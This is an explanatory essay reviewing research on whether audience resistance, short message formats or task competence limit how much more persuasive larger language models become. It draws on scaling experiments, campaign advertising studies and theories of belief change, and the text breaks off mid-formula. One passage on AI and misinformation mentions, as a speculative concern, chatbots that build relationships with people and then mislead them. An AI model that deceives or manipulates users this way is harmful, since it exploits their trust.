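# Do limits on human persuadability cap the persuasive gains from larger language models?

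## What a limit on persuasion would be and how persuasion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. It can argue for almost any political position on request, and since 2022 researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether its arguments change what people think. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues surveyed this work in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). They count a text as persuasion when someone deliberately uses it to push people's views or actions in a chosen direction, and they include only studies that recorded how people responded. Five influences on persuasiveness recur in their survey: whether the system holds a conversation or sends a fixed text, the model's scale and capability, the prompt's design, personalisation to the reader, and whether the reader knows that an AI wrote the text.

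Larger language models do better than smaller ones on many tasks, but the gains in persuasion can be small. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that leading models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or less. The extra size might have added nothing that helps a model persuade. The format might also have limited the gains, since a 200-word message has room for only a few arguments. Or the audience might have been the limit, because readers had already moved about as far as anyone could move them. If the audience sets the limit, a better persuader of any kind would gain little, but if the format does, the same model could do much better in a long conversation.

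### The standard experiment

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the single-message study, describes a procedure whose main parts the same group kept in its later experiments with conversation. The researchers recruited 25,982 American adults online. Each person reported age, gender, education, party and ideology, answered three political knowledge questions, and had to pass an attention check. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of ten policy stances, for example that the United States should abolish the electoral college. They also randomly assigned people to read a message by a language model (75% probability), a message by a human writer (5%) or nothing (20%, the control group). For people in the AI group, they randomly chose a size class, a model within that class and one of the three messages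 that the model had written on the issue. Everyone then answered four questions about the stance on a scale from 0 to 100.

Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups should start with much the same mix of conservatives, liberals, experts and sceptics. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

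The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average answers, in percentage points (pp). For example, if mean agreement is 50 in the control group and 56 among people who read the message, the effect is 6 pp. Every reader could have moved by 6 points, or one in ten could have moved by 60 while the message could not reach the other nine. The effect is therefore not the percentage of readers who changed their minds.

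Small differences between models are also hard to measure. Suppose each group in the invented case has 1,000 people and individual answers have a standard deviation of 28 points. The margin of error on the 6 pp estimate is then about ±2.5 pp. To measure a difference between two models to within half a point, the researchers would need about 24,000 readers for each model. Experimenters partly address this by adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge to remove some of the noise, and by fitting one trend through many models at once.

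Control groups differ from study to study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had a persuasive chat with people who did not, and asked for their opinions before and after. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later contest between AI and human persuaders, gave the control group a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. This "active control" subtracts any effect that chatting itself has on people's answers, so an effect measured against it is not quite the same quantity as an effect measured against a control group that had no chat.

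### Model scale and post-training

Researchers measure a model's scale in two ways. The single-message study counted parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The *Levers* study estimated the computation used in the main training run, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The two measures can rank models differently. Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B (8 billion versus 14 billion), but its training used about twice as much computation because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Qwen1.5-14B on 4 trillion.

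The open models in the single-message study range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, a factor of about a thousand. On an ordinary axis wide enough for the largest, the small models would all crowd against the left edge, so researchers use a logarithmic axis, on which every multiplication by ten takes up the same width. A straight, steady climb on a logarithmic axis becomes a curve that rises fast and then flattens on an ordinary one, and Hackenburg and colleagues printed both versions side by side. The two studies also report slopes in different units. The single-message study gives the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, which corresponds to multiplying the parameters by about 2.7, while the *Levers* study gives the gain per tenfold increase in computation. A slope of 1 pp on the natural scale equals 2.3 pp per tenfold increase, but even after this conversion one slope is for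 parameters and the other is for computation.

Post-training complicates comparisons of scale. After its main training run, a model only continues the text it receives. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, with methods that vary by company and are mostly secret. If a large commercial model persuades no better than a small one, its size may have added little, or its post-training may have made it less persuasive. To separate these effects, the single-message study trained all its open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. The *Levers* study did the same with 100,000 sample dialogues, and estimated the trend for these models separately from the trend for models that companies had post-trained themselves.

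### A curve that flattens and a curve that stops

Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with a ceiling. Under diminishing returns, each additional billion parameters adds less persuasion than the billion before, but the effect may still rise without limit. A ceiling is a level that the effect approaches but cannot pass. Two invented formulas show the difference. In both, E is the persuasive effect in percentage points and N is the number of parameters in billions.

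Logarithmic: E = 5 + 2.6 × log₁₀(N / 10)

Saturating: E = 10 × √N / (√10 + √N)

In the logarithmic formula, the effect rises by 2.6 pp for every tenfold increase in model size, however large the model already is. In the saturating formula, the fraction approaches 1 as N grows, so the effect approaches 10 pp but never reaches it.

| Parameters | Logarithmic curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
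| 1 billion | 2.4 pp | 2.4 pp |
| 10 billion | 5.0 pp | 5.0 pp |
| 100 billion | 7.6 pp | 7.6 pp |
| 1 trillion | 10.2 pp | 9.1 pp |
| 10 trillion | 12.8 pp | 9.7 pp |

Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, the curves never differ by more than about 0.1 pp, so an experiment with a margin of error of 2 pp, or even 0.5 pp, could not distinguish them. Pharmacologists have the same difficulty when they relate a drug's dose to its effect. According to *Pharmacokinetic pharmacodynamic modeling of analgesics and sedatives in children*, a review of such methods, a saturating relationship is practically logarithmic between 20% and 80% of the maximum effect, but the logarithmic model fails at high concentrations because it has no maximum. The invented models with 1 to 100 billion parameters are between 24% and 76% of their ceiling, which is within the 20% to 80% range.

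So a flattening trend among existing models is weak evidence of a ceiling. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a "log scaling law" and wrote of an "imminent ceiling", but a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Predicting one requires a different curve or a separate argument about what larger models do better. The published version is more careful. It compares several curves and limits the possible "effective ceiling" to single messages.

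Any effect measured on a 0 to 100 scale has a maximum. If the control group averages 50, the largest possible effect is 50 pp. On the logarithmic curve above, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about seventeen successive tenfold increases in size to reach that maximum, so the bound doesn't matter in practice for the average reader. A ceiling far below the end of the scale would matter, but something other than the scale would have to cause it.

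### Five sources of a plateau

The end of the scale can still limit how far particular people move. Someone who starts at 90 has only 10 points of headroom, the most they can rise. An audience that largely agrees already will show small effects however good the persuader is, which is why the single-message study used issues on which average opinion was moderate. Economists who study yes-or-no outcomes, such as votes, correct for headroom with the persuasion rate, which is the effect divided by the share of people who would not have taken the action anyway. If 60% would agree without a message and 64% agree with it, the effect is 4 pp and the persuasion rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. If only 20% would have agreed without it, the same 4 pp effect is a persuasion rate of 5%. This calculation assumes that the message drives nobody away. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion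 via Difference-In-Differences*, point out that a small average effect can arise because few people were open to persuasion, or because the message won over only a small share of those who were.

A plateau can also occur because models already meet the basic requirements of the task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. The smallest models often fail to meet these requirements, and an incoherent message persuades nobody. Once a model earns all three points every time, making it larger can't raise its score. Such a plateau would reflect a limit on what size improves, and people might still be open to much more persuasion.

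The format may also have limited persuasion. The messages in that study were 150 to 250 words long, and readers could not raise objections. Perhaps no writer, human or machine, can be much more persuasive in so little space.

A limit of this kind would also depend on the topic, holding on some issues and not on others. People who have heard the arguments about immigration for twenty years may find nothing new in any message about it, while they may have hardly any opinion on a proposal about public-sector pensions.

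Finally, a limit could come from the audience: what people already believe, how wary they are of a stranger's claims, and how much attention they are willing to give. An audience limit in the strong sense would hold regardless of the persuader or the format.

These explanations predict different results in two kinds of experiment. One improves the persuader while keeping the people, topics and format the same, and the other changes the format but keeps the same persuader.

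| Source of the plateau | A better persuader, all else fixed | The same persuader in a roomier format |
|---|---|---|
| End of the response scale | No gain among people near 100, gains among people far below it | The same pattern |
| Basic task requirements | No gain from a model that is merely more reliable, a gain from a persuader with better arguments | Size may matter again if the new format is harder to handle |
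| Format | Little gain for anyone | A clear gain |
| Topic | Little gain on that topic, more on others | Little gain on that topic, more on others |
| Audience | Little gain on any topic | Little gain on any topic |

Researchers have run both kinds of experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the issues and the text chat fixed and varied the persuader among ordinary people, champion debaters and AI. They also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had the same model persuade some people in conversation and others with a fixed message.

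Such tests can rule out a limit more easily than they can establish one. If a new persuader raises the effect on the same audience from 6 to 9 percentage points, then 6 points was not that audience's limit, although 12 may be. If a larger model does not raise the effect, the audience may have reached its limit, or the model may be no better at persuading. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody has a measure of persuasive skill that is independent of the people being persuaded.

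The sources can also be hard to separate. If readers stop taking things in after 200 words, the short message and their short attention span impose the same limit, and a longer text would not help. A conversation might help if it holds their attention for longer. Changing the persuader also often changes the format, since an AI writes far more per reply than a person does unless its length is restricted.

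### Three positions

One position is that people can only be persuaded so far. Its supporters cite theories of communication that, in the words of Hackenburg and colleagues, suggest "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", and they expect able persuaders of every kind to have similarly modest effects. A narrower position is that the limit applies only to short messages. On this view, even mid-sized models already write a competent 200-word argument, so a larger model can improve little on it, and the small gains don't show how far the same readers could move in other circumstances. A third position is that models differ in persuasive ability in ways that short messages don't show. Its supporters expect those differences to appear when a model can answer objections, is trained specifically to persuade, or talks to the same person repeatedly.

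## The case that audiences set the limit

The best support for the audience limit comes from political scientists' studies of election campaigns, which were paying people to persuade voters long before language models existed. These professionals have large budgets and strong reasons to win, but they move people only slightly, and one professional's message works about as well as another's.

### Small effects from professional persuaders

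In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November of that year, they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either recent campaign adverts or a car insurance advert. Everyone then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they meant to vote.

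On average, an advert moved ratings of its target candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale four points long, equal to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero even with so many participants.

A small average can hide large effects that cancel out. For example, an attack on Donald Trump might win over Democrats but drive Republicans closer to him. Many theories also predict that a message works only with the right sender, audience and moment. Coppock and colleagues therefore compared viewers from different parties, battleground states with other states, primaries with the general election, attacks with positive adverts, and candidates' adverts with those of outside groups. They found no large differences. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic adverts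 than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no such pattern. The average effects varied between experiments by no more than chance could plausibly produce.

If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would know of one advert in May that backfired by nearly half a point, one in October that worked by more than half a point, and two more in October that backfired. Theorists could then have tried to explain what set these adverts apart, when the differences may have been sampling noise.

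People in a survey watch the advert they are given, but voters at home may not. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns sent mail, made phone calls, knocked on doors or bought advertising. In their preprint, contact within two months of a general election raised the candidate's vote share by 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one vote for every 800 people, which they call zero for practical purposes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) likewise found that digital adverts shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on precinct vote shares.

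Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Canvassers tailored each conversation by asking which issue mattered most to the voter and then explaining the candidates' records on it. The average effect was again zero. This result is stronger evidence against the rival explanations than any advertising experiment provides, because a voter on the doorstep can object and ask questions, and the canvasser can be sure that the voter heard the message.

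*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the largest collection of advertising tests, 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had every eligible experiment, so journals' preference for striking results and campaigns' secrecy could not skew the findings. Respondents watched an advert or a public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

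Estimates of individual adverts' effects vary partly because of sampling error. Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the variation expected from sampling error to estimate how much the adverts' true effects differ.

| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Advert two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly below presidential level | 2.27 pp | 1.42 pp | 5.1 pp |
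| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 pp | 0.47 pp | 2.1 pp |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 pp | 0.34 pp | 1.5 pp |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the effects follow a bell curve, an advert at that level has a larger effect than about 98% of the others. In the 2020 presidential race, replacing an average advert with one that good would have gained a campaign about 0.7 percentage points per viewer.

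Messages about issues aren't dramatically more persuasive than messages about candidates, even though people may be unusually hard to persuade about candidates. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. The effects were similar across political parties, and no message increased donations to environmental causes.

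### From small differences to a limit

The argument needs evidence that changing the message makes little difference, as well as evidence that effects are small. If effects are small only because most existing messages are poor, a better writer could still persuade more people.

Communication researchers often write two versions of a message that differ in one respect, such as whether it tells a story, admits the other side's arguments, uses humour or stresses losses rather than gains, and then measure which version persuades more. Across 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, with 280,591 participants, the average correlation between the version people saw and how far they agreed was about 0.10 for the median choice. That is low on a scale where 0 means the version makes no difference and 1 means it fully determines agreement. Even under the conditions that most favoured each choice, such as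 a particular audience or topic, the correlation typically rose by only 0.06.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether anyone could predict which adverts would work. Research assistants rated the adverts on features that academics and campaign consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, the messenger and the use of facts. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a significant result in the same direction in every set of elections with data. More "pushy" adverts improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably change voting intention. Language models also seem to gain little from such strategies. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had models customise their messages to the reader or engage the reader in more elaborate thinking, two techniques that theorists consider effective, and found roughly equal persuasion across conditions.

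The case for an audience limit now has four steps:

1. Skilled and well-funded persuaders move people by a few points at most.
2. Their messages vary in tone, sender, content and style, yet the effects vary by only a point or two.
3. The quality of a message therefore has little influence on how far people move, and a better writer has little to gain.
4. What all these attempts have in common is an audience that resists persuasion, and that audience will resist a larger language model too.

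The first two steps are findings, with some exceptions. The third extends those findings from existing writers to better ones, and the fourth gives a cause. If the argument holds, it explains the small persuasive gains from model scale without assuming anything about what larger models can do. A larger model might write much better arguments and still be almost no more persuasive, because readers would give those arguments as little weight as they give everyone else's.

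### Why people might resist

In his influential book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into reception and acceptance. To be persuaded, a person has to notice and understand a message, and then accept it rather than reject it as contrary to what they already believe. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the product of the probabilities of these two steps.

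The people who would be easiest to convince are often the hardest to reach, because attention to politics makes people more likely to receive a political message but less likely to accept it. Suppose a keen follower of politics receives 90% of messages but accepts only 10% of those, because she knows enough to recognise arguments from the other side. A person with no interest in politics receives only 10% but accepts 90% of those. Each is persuaded by 9% of all messages. Someone in between, who receives half and accepts half of those, is persuaded by 25%.

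Experiments remove most of the reception problem because researchers show people the message and check that they are paying attention. That leaves acceptance as the limit on the effect. Doorstep conversations also remove most of the reception problem, so in Zaller's terms, the average effect of zero among Working America's voters suggests that acceptance was the limit there too.

Kalla and Broockman explain why acceptance might be so rare near an election. By then, voters have seen most of the relevant arguments in the news and kept the ones they care about, so they learn nothing new from another leaflet. They also know each candidate's party, and most already agree with their own party on the issues. A Republican who learns something unwelcome about a Republican candidate still has many reasons to vote for him. Zaller's work also suggests that messages can persuade by bringing a consideration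 to mind, but during a campaign both sides have already done this with their own considerations.

A simple model of belief updating makes the effect of strong prior beliefs more exact. Suppose someone rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and a message gives reasons to rate it at 80. A person who weighs both sensibly moves part of the way:

Movement = (80 − 40) × P / (P + M)

P measures how uncertain the person is about their own view, and M measures how unreliable they think the message is (both are variances, the squares of standard deviations). With invented values, the model gives these results:

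| | Message of low reliability (M = 400) | Message of high reliability (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain reader (P = 100) | 8 points | 20 points |
| Confident reader (P = 25) | 2.4 points | 8 points |

The confident reader moves much less in both columns. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) likewise explains that strong attitudes resist change because people who want to be accurate need more evidence when they have less doubt. But a more convincing message moves both readers further, and the proportional increase is larger for the confident reader. Strong priors therefore reduce the effect of a given message but don't prevent a better message from persuading more.

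Other people may not be trying to be accurate. Druckman describes an experiment by Stanley and colleagues (2020), who asked people about low-profile policies such as fracking and drone strikes, gave them arguments for their view, against it or both, and then asked again. Most people kept their original opinion whichever arguments they read, and the researchers concluded that people protect the opinions they already have. A reader with that motive might explain away even a stronger opposing argument. This comes closer to a true ceiling than a strong prior does, because better evidence might not help. Researchers dispute the effect of prior attitudes, though. Druckman also cites Guess and Coppock (2020), who found that messages on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty persuaded people regardless of how extreme their views were or how important those views were to them.

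Limited attention could have a similar result. According to theories that Druckman reviews, people who put effort into a message judge its arguments, while people who don't rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's party or apparent expertise. If most people rely on these shortcuts, a larger model could be barely more persuasive, however good its arguments became. But effort depends on the topic and the situation, so the quality of the arguments could matter more if something got people to think harder.

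### Vigilance as a filter

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to expect resistance. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than critics of propaganda and advertising suppose. Humans depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes lie or make mistakes. People who believed everything would be easy to exploit, so humans developed ways to check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and assess the reasons given.

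Mercier's account of vigilance is often used to argue for small effects, and it does explain why a stranger's bare assertion seldom changes anyone's mind. But vigilance exists because communication is useful, so it has to let good information through. Someone who rejected every claim would be safe from liars but would learn nothing from other people.

Suppose a man thinks his city can easily afford to raise public pensions. A stranger tells him it can't, and he dismisses the claim. The stranger then shows him the city's budget, which he trusts, and points to the line where pension costs overtake spending on schools. Now he may change his mind. His vigilance worked as it should both times, but the second time he was given a better reason. A persuader who could find the right document for each listener would do better than one who couldn't, even with an equally vigilant audience.

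On Mercier's account, the gains from a better persuader depend on what has improved. Smoother prose should add little once a message is clear, and a bare claim of authority from a source that people don't trust should also add little. Relevant facts that a reader can check, or an answer to the reader's actual objection, should add more. People can still accept false claims despite their vigilance, because a reader may have no quick way to check an invented statistic, and a false reason that looks good can pass the same test as a true one.

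### The case applied to AI

Simon, Altay and Mercier's *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) applies these ideas to generative AI. Many commentators feared that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, higher in quality and better targeted. Simon and colleagues answer each fear separately, with some answers about who sees misinformation and others about whether it changes minds.

They answer the argument about quantity by pointing to limited exposure. False stories are already abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumes few of them, and a small group that seeks them out accounts for most of the consumption. A larger supply also won't give people more time to read. Limited exposure is part of their answer on quality too, since most people get their news from mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. They also argue that, because reliable content is so much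 more common and AI could improve it too, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

Exposure doesn't explain the small gains from model scale, because everyone in the AI group of the single-message experiment read a message, whichever model had written it. Exposure matters for the separate question of how AI could affect a whole electorate.

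Other parts of the commentary do concern persuadability. Simon and colleagues note that propagandists could already make their material look more professional and often don't, perhaps because polish would make it seem less authentic. They report that targeting messages to particular groups has small and inconsistent effects, and that the models of 2023 had no direct information about their users. They also expect political advertising, targeted or not, to keep having small effects "because persuasion is difficult". That prediction rests on much the same research as the four-step argument above, so it has the same weaknesses. A footnote mentions chatbots that might build relationships with people and then mislead them, but they set the idea aside as speculative. Their case is therefore strongest when AI is used only as a cheaper way to write articles and adverts.

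Three years later, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, an unreviewed preprint. They expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They think most people will go on consuming little political news and that it will remain "difficult to durably change public opinion at scale". They see larger effects elsewhere, for example in cheaper monitoring and content production for groups with few resources, and in governments that build their preferred narratives into AI systems.

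Nyhan and colleagues' prediction is narrower than a ceiling on persuasion because it covers only opinion change that happens "durably" and "at scale." A model could move the people who talk to it by 15 percentage points, and public opinion could still remain the same because few people talked to it or because the change faded within weeks. Nyhan and colleagues can therefore be right about public opinion even if better models persuade much better in experiments. Showing that audiences limit persuasion itself would also require evidence about the immediate effect.

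### Where the inference weakens

The third step of the argument is that because existing messages differ little in their effects, better ones would bring only small gains. But the people who made those messages work in the same industry, learn from the same campaigns and produce short videos for the same kinds of candidates. Coppock and colleagues also picked prominent adverts that campaigns had already chosen to release, so weaker drafts had probably dropped out. Small differences among such similar messages don't show how much more a persuader could achieve by knowing far more facts or answering each viewer's objection.

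Even within this group, the differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. In the 2020 presidential race, an advert two standard deviations above average would have had nearly twice the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign and found that adverts vary enough that it should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing them to find the better ones.

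The experiments on message design have a related problem. A correlation of 0.10 means a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions of a message. With a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the invented example earlier, that would be 5.6 points, more than the whole effect of a typical campaign advert. The true gap is probably smaller, since the studies averaged about 244 participants each and weak results may have gone unpublished. Still, a difference that communication researchers call small would be large in an AI experiment. These studies also compare messages only with each other, not with a control group that received no message. Two excellent messages would show the same small gap as two useless ones, so the correlation doesn't measure how persuadable people are.

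In 28 of the 30 design choices, the better version in one study could plausibly be the worse version in the next. For a typical choice, the correlation expected in a new study ranged from −0.16 to 0.37. So the choice of message can matter quite a lot in a particular case, but general rules don't predict which version will be more persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues found the same with adverts. These results count against simple rules for persuasion, but they are weaker evidence about a persuader who could judge each case well. Whether larger models have such judgement is an open question that research on general rules can't answer.

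The fourth step attributes the limit to the audience, but similar audiences move further when they face a different choice. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 pp on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and the ballot shows no party label, compared with 0.13 pp close to general elections. Working America's canvassers also had larger-than-usual effects in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election. They evidently could persuade people, and many voters were open to persuasion, but seldom about a choice between a Republican and a Democrat in the last weeks of a campaign.

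Some voters were persuadable even then. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments in several states to find out which groups responded, and then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this approach gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when there are groups that a persuader could move if it could identify them.

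The results for famous candidates may be a poor guide to the AI experiments, most of which are about policies. In the data of Hewitt and colleagues, the average effect of an advert rises from 0.85 pp in the presidential race, where nearly everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump, to 2.27 pp in the mostly lesser-known races of 2018. The difference between good and average adverts grows too. In all three sets of races, the standard deviation of the adverts' effects is between about 40% and 63% of the average effect.

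This suggests that an audience might limit persuasion in another way, by acting as a multiplier on a persuader's effect. A persuader twice as good would then have twice the effect everywhere, which would mean an extra 0.85 pp in the presidential race and an extra 2.27 pp in the 2018 races. If there were a ceiling, good adverts would bunch together just below it. The roughly steady ratio fits a multiplier somewhat better than a ceiling, but three sets of races with wide margins of error aren't enough to decide between them. Under a multiplier, a stubborn audience would make the gains from a better model small and hard to measure, but would never end them.

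Druckman points out that when a message fails, researchers often infer that the audience was protecting its beliefs, "even though it could be that the message simply was not compelling". Repeating the experiment with similar messages can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to test a clearly different kind of persuader or directly measure why people reject the message.

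## The case that short messages leave larger models nothing to improve

If mid-sized models already write competent 200-word arguments, larger models can improve on them only a little, no matter how open readers are to persuasion. The single-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues provides the main evidence for this explanation.

### The experiment with 24 models

The researchers ran the experiment in April and May 2024. Of the 24 models, 22 were open models, which anyone can download and train further. They came from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to isolating the effect of size. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time. Their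 developers keep the sizes secret, so Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each, a deliberately low figure given unconfirmed reports of about 1.7 trillion.

Each model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, for a total of 720. The issues included border restrictions, assisted suicide, votes for convicted felons and the privatisation of veterans' healthcare. The three prompts differed only in wording, and each asked for a persuasive message of about 200 words. The models had no information about the reader, and the researchers did not train them for persuasion. For comparison, some participants read a message by a human writer. There was one such message for each issue, and earlier research had found these messages persuasive.

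Giving every open model the same brief instruction training made them comparable, but it might have left them less persuasive than models post-trained by their developers. To check this, the researchers ran a pilot study with 2,325 people. They trained Llama-2-7B on three different public datasets and compared the resulting versions with the one post-trained by its developer, Meta. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

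Going by the random assignment probabilities, each commercial model had about 2,400 readers, while each of the 14 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer had about 350. The results for individual small models are therefore much less certain than those for the largest models.

### How much size added

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each message compared with the control group, then fitted a line relating those effects to the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count, allowing for differences between messages, models and issues. The effect was 5.77 percentage points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48) for a model of average size, and it rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the logarithm.

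A unit of the natural logarithm is an awkward quantity, but it converts easily:

Gain per doubling of parameters = 1.26 × ln 2 = 1.26 × 0.693 ≈ 0.9 pp

Gain per tenfold increase = 1.26 × ln 10 = 1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9 pp

The interval for a tenfold increase runs from about 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points. The line rises by nearly 9 points between the smallest open model and the largest, which is more than the average effect of a message.

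The slope changed little when the researchers assumed a trillion parameters or more for the commercial models, when they accounted for differences between model families, or when they dropped the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages were often incoherent. The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. If such people are easier to persuade, the estimated effects would all be too large, but the comparison between small and large models would probably change little.

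The best-known result is that neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is less than a fortieth of their assumed size. But the experiment could have missed a 2 pp advantage for a commercial model, because with 350 readers for the small model and a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the earlier example, the margin of error on the difference is about ±3 pp. Still, the fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 pp between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, so the lack of a clear difference is some evidence that the real curve is flatter than the line at the largest sizes.

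In an earlier study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic compared three generations of its Claude models and found that each generation wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before, among both its compact models and its most capable ones. But each new generation also had new training data and post-training, so this trend can't show how much any change in size contributed. Anthropic also found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, and arguments by humans.

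Static messages by later models have had effects of about the same size as those of 2024. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of holding a conversation. The effect was 6.1 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5, whose training may have used five or six times as much computation. Both figures come from British participants and issues, but from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide.

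Much stronger models now exist than those in the 24-model experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) note in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the experiment stopped at Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo and used only single messages. They tested seven later models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but both teams used conversations rather than single messages. For short messages, the claim that size adds little among the largest models still rests mainly on models from 2024.

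### Why the gains might run out

The slope alone doesn't explain why larger models persuade better. They might, for example, use more emotional language or give more detail. If so, future models could do more of the same. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and share of moral and emotional words. None of these reliably predicted which models were more persuasive.

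Only task completion did, the score from 0 to 3 for being legible, on topic and on the assigned side. Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements, and a third researcher settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the agreed scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the full set.

Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply as the score increased from 2.5 to 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models had perfect scores.

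The researchers then put model size and task completion into the same analysis, which in effect tests whether a larger model persuades better than a smaller one with the same task completion score. The slope for size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion.

Suppose, for example, that every competent message moves readers by 8 percentage points and every failed message moves nobody. A small model that succeeds six times in ten has an average effect of 4.8 points, and a large model that always succeeds has an average of 8 points. The large model's average is higher only because it never fails, since its successful messages are no more persuasive than the small model's. An even larger model would have the same 8-point average.

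In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models. In the published paper, they call it only a "potential mediator", meaning a possible step by which greater size makes a model more persuasive. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, made a stronger claim when it announced that the largest models' advantage "wasn't due to some rhetorical magic" and came simply from writing legible, relevant messages more often.

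The published wording is right, and Hackenburg and colleagues give most of the reasons. They didn't plan this analysis. They also couldn't randomly assign a model's size or its score, so both may be related to something they didn't measure. A larger model probably knows more relevant facts and reasons more consistently. If those abilities improve along with task completion, adjusting for the score also removes part of their effect and wrongly attributes that part to task completion.

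The analysis covered only 24 models, and size and task completion rose together, so it has limited information for separating their effects. The slope for size may still be above zero even though it is no longer statistically significant.

The score also separates competent arguments from failed ones but not from excellent ones, so a bland 200-word argument about border policy would get the same 3 out of 3 as an excellent one. The commercial models had perfect scores and so could not improve on this measure, but their arguments might still have been able to get better.

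A cleaner test would show readers only messages with full marks for task completion, from models of every size, so that failed messages could not affect the comparison. If larger models still persuaded better, task completion could not be the whole explanation. If they didn't, the case for that explanation would be much stronger.

### Two findings with different predictions

The paper's two main findings are both consistent with the results for 2024 models but imply different gains for larger ones. If the fitted logarithmic line continues, models with 3 trillion and 30 trillion parameters would be 2.9 pp and 5.8 pp more persuasive, respectively, than one with 300 billion. But if larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably, further gains should be close to zero, because models with 300 billion parameters already complete it every time.

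Both can't be right beyond the range of the experiment. The published version addresses this by comparing the logarithmic line with four other curves, which the preprint had not done. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. It starts flat, climbs through the middle sizes and then levels off. In a simple form, it is:

E = L × N^b / (N^b + k^b)

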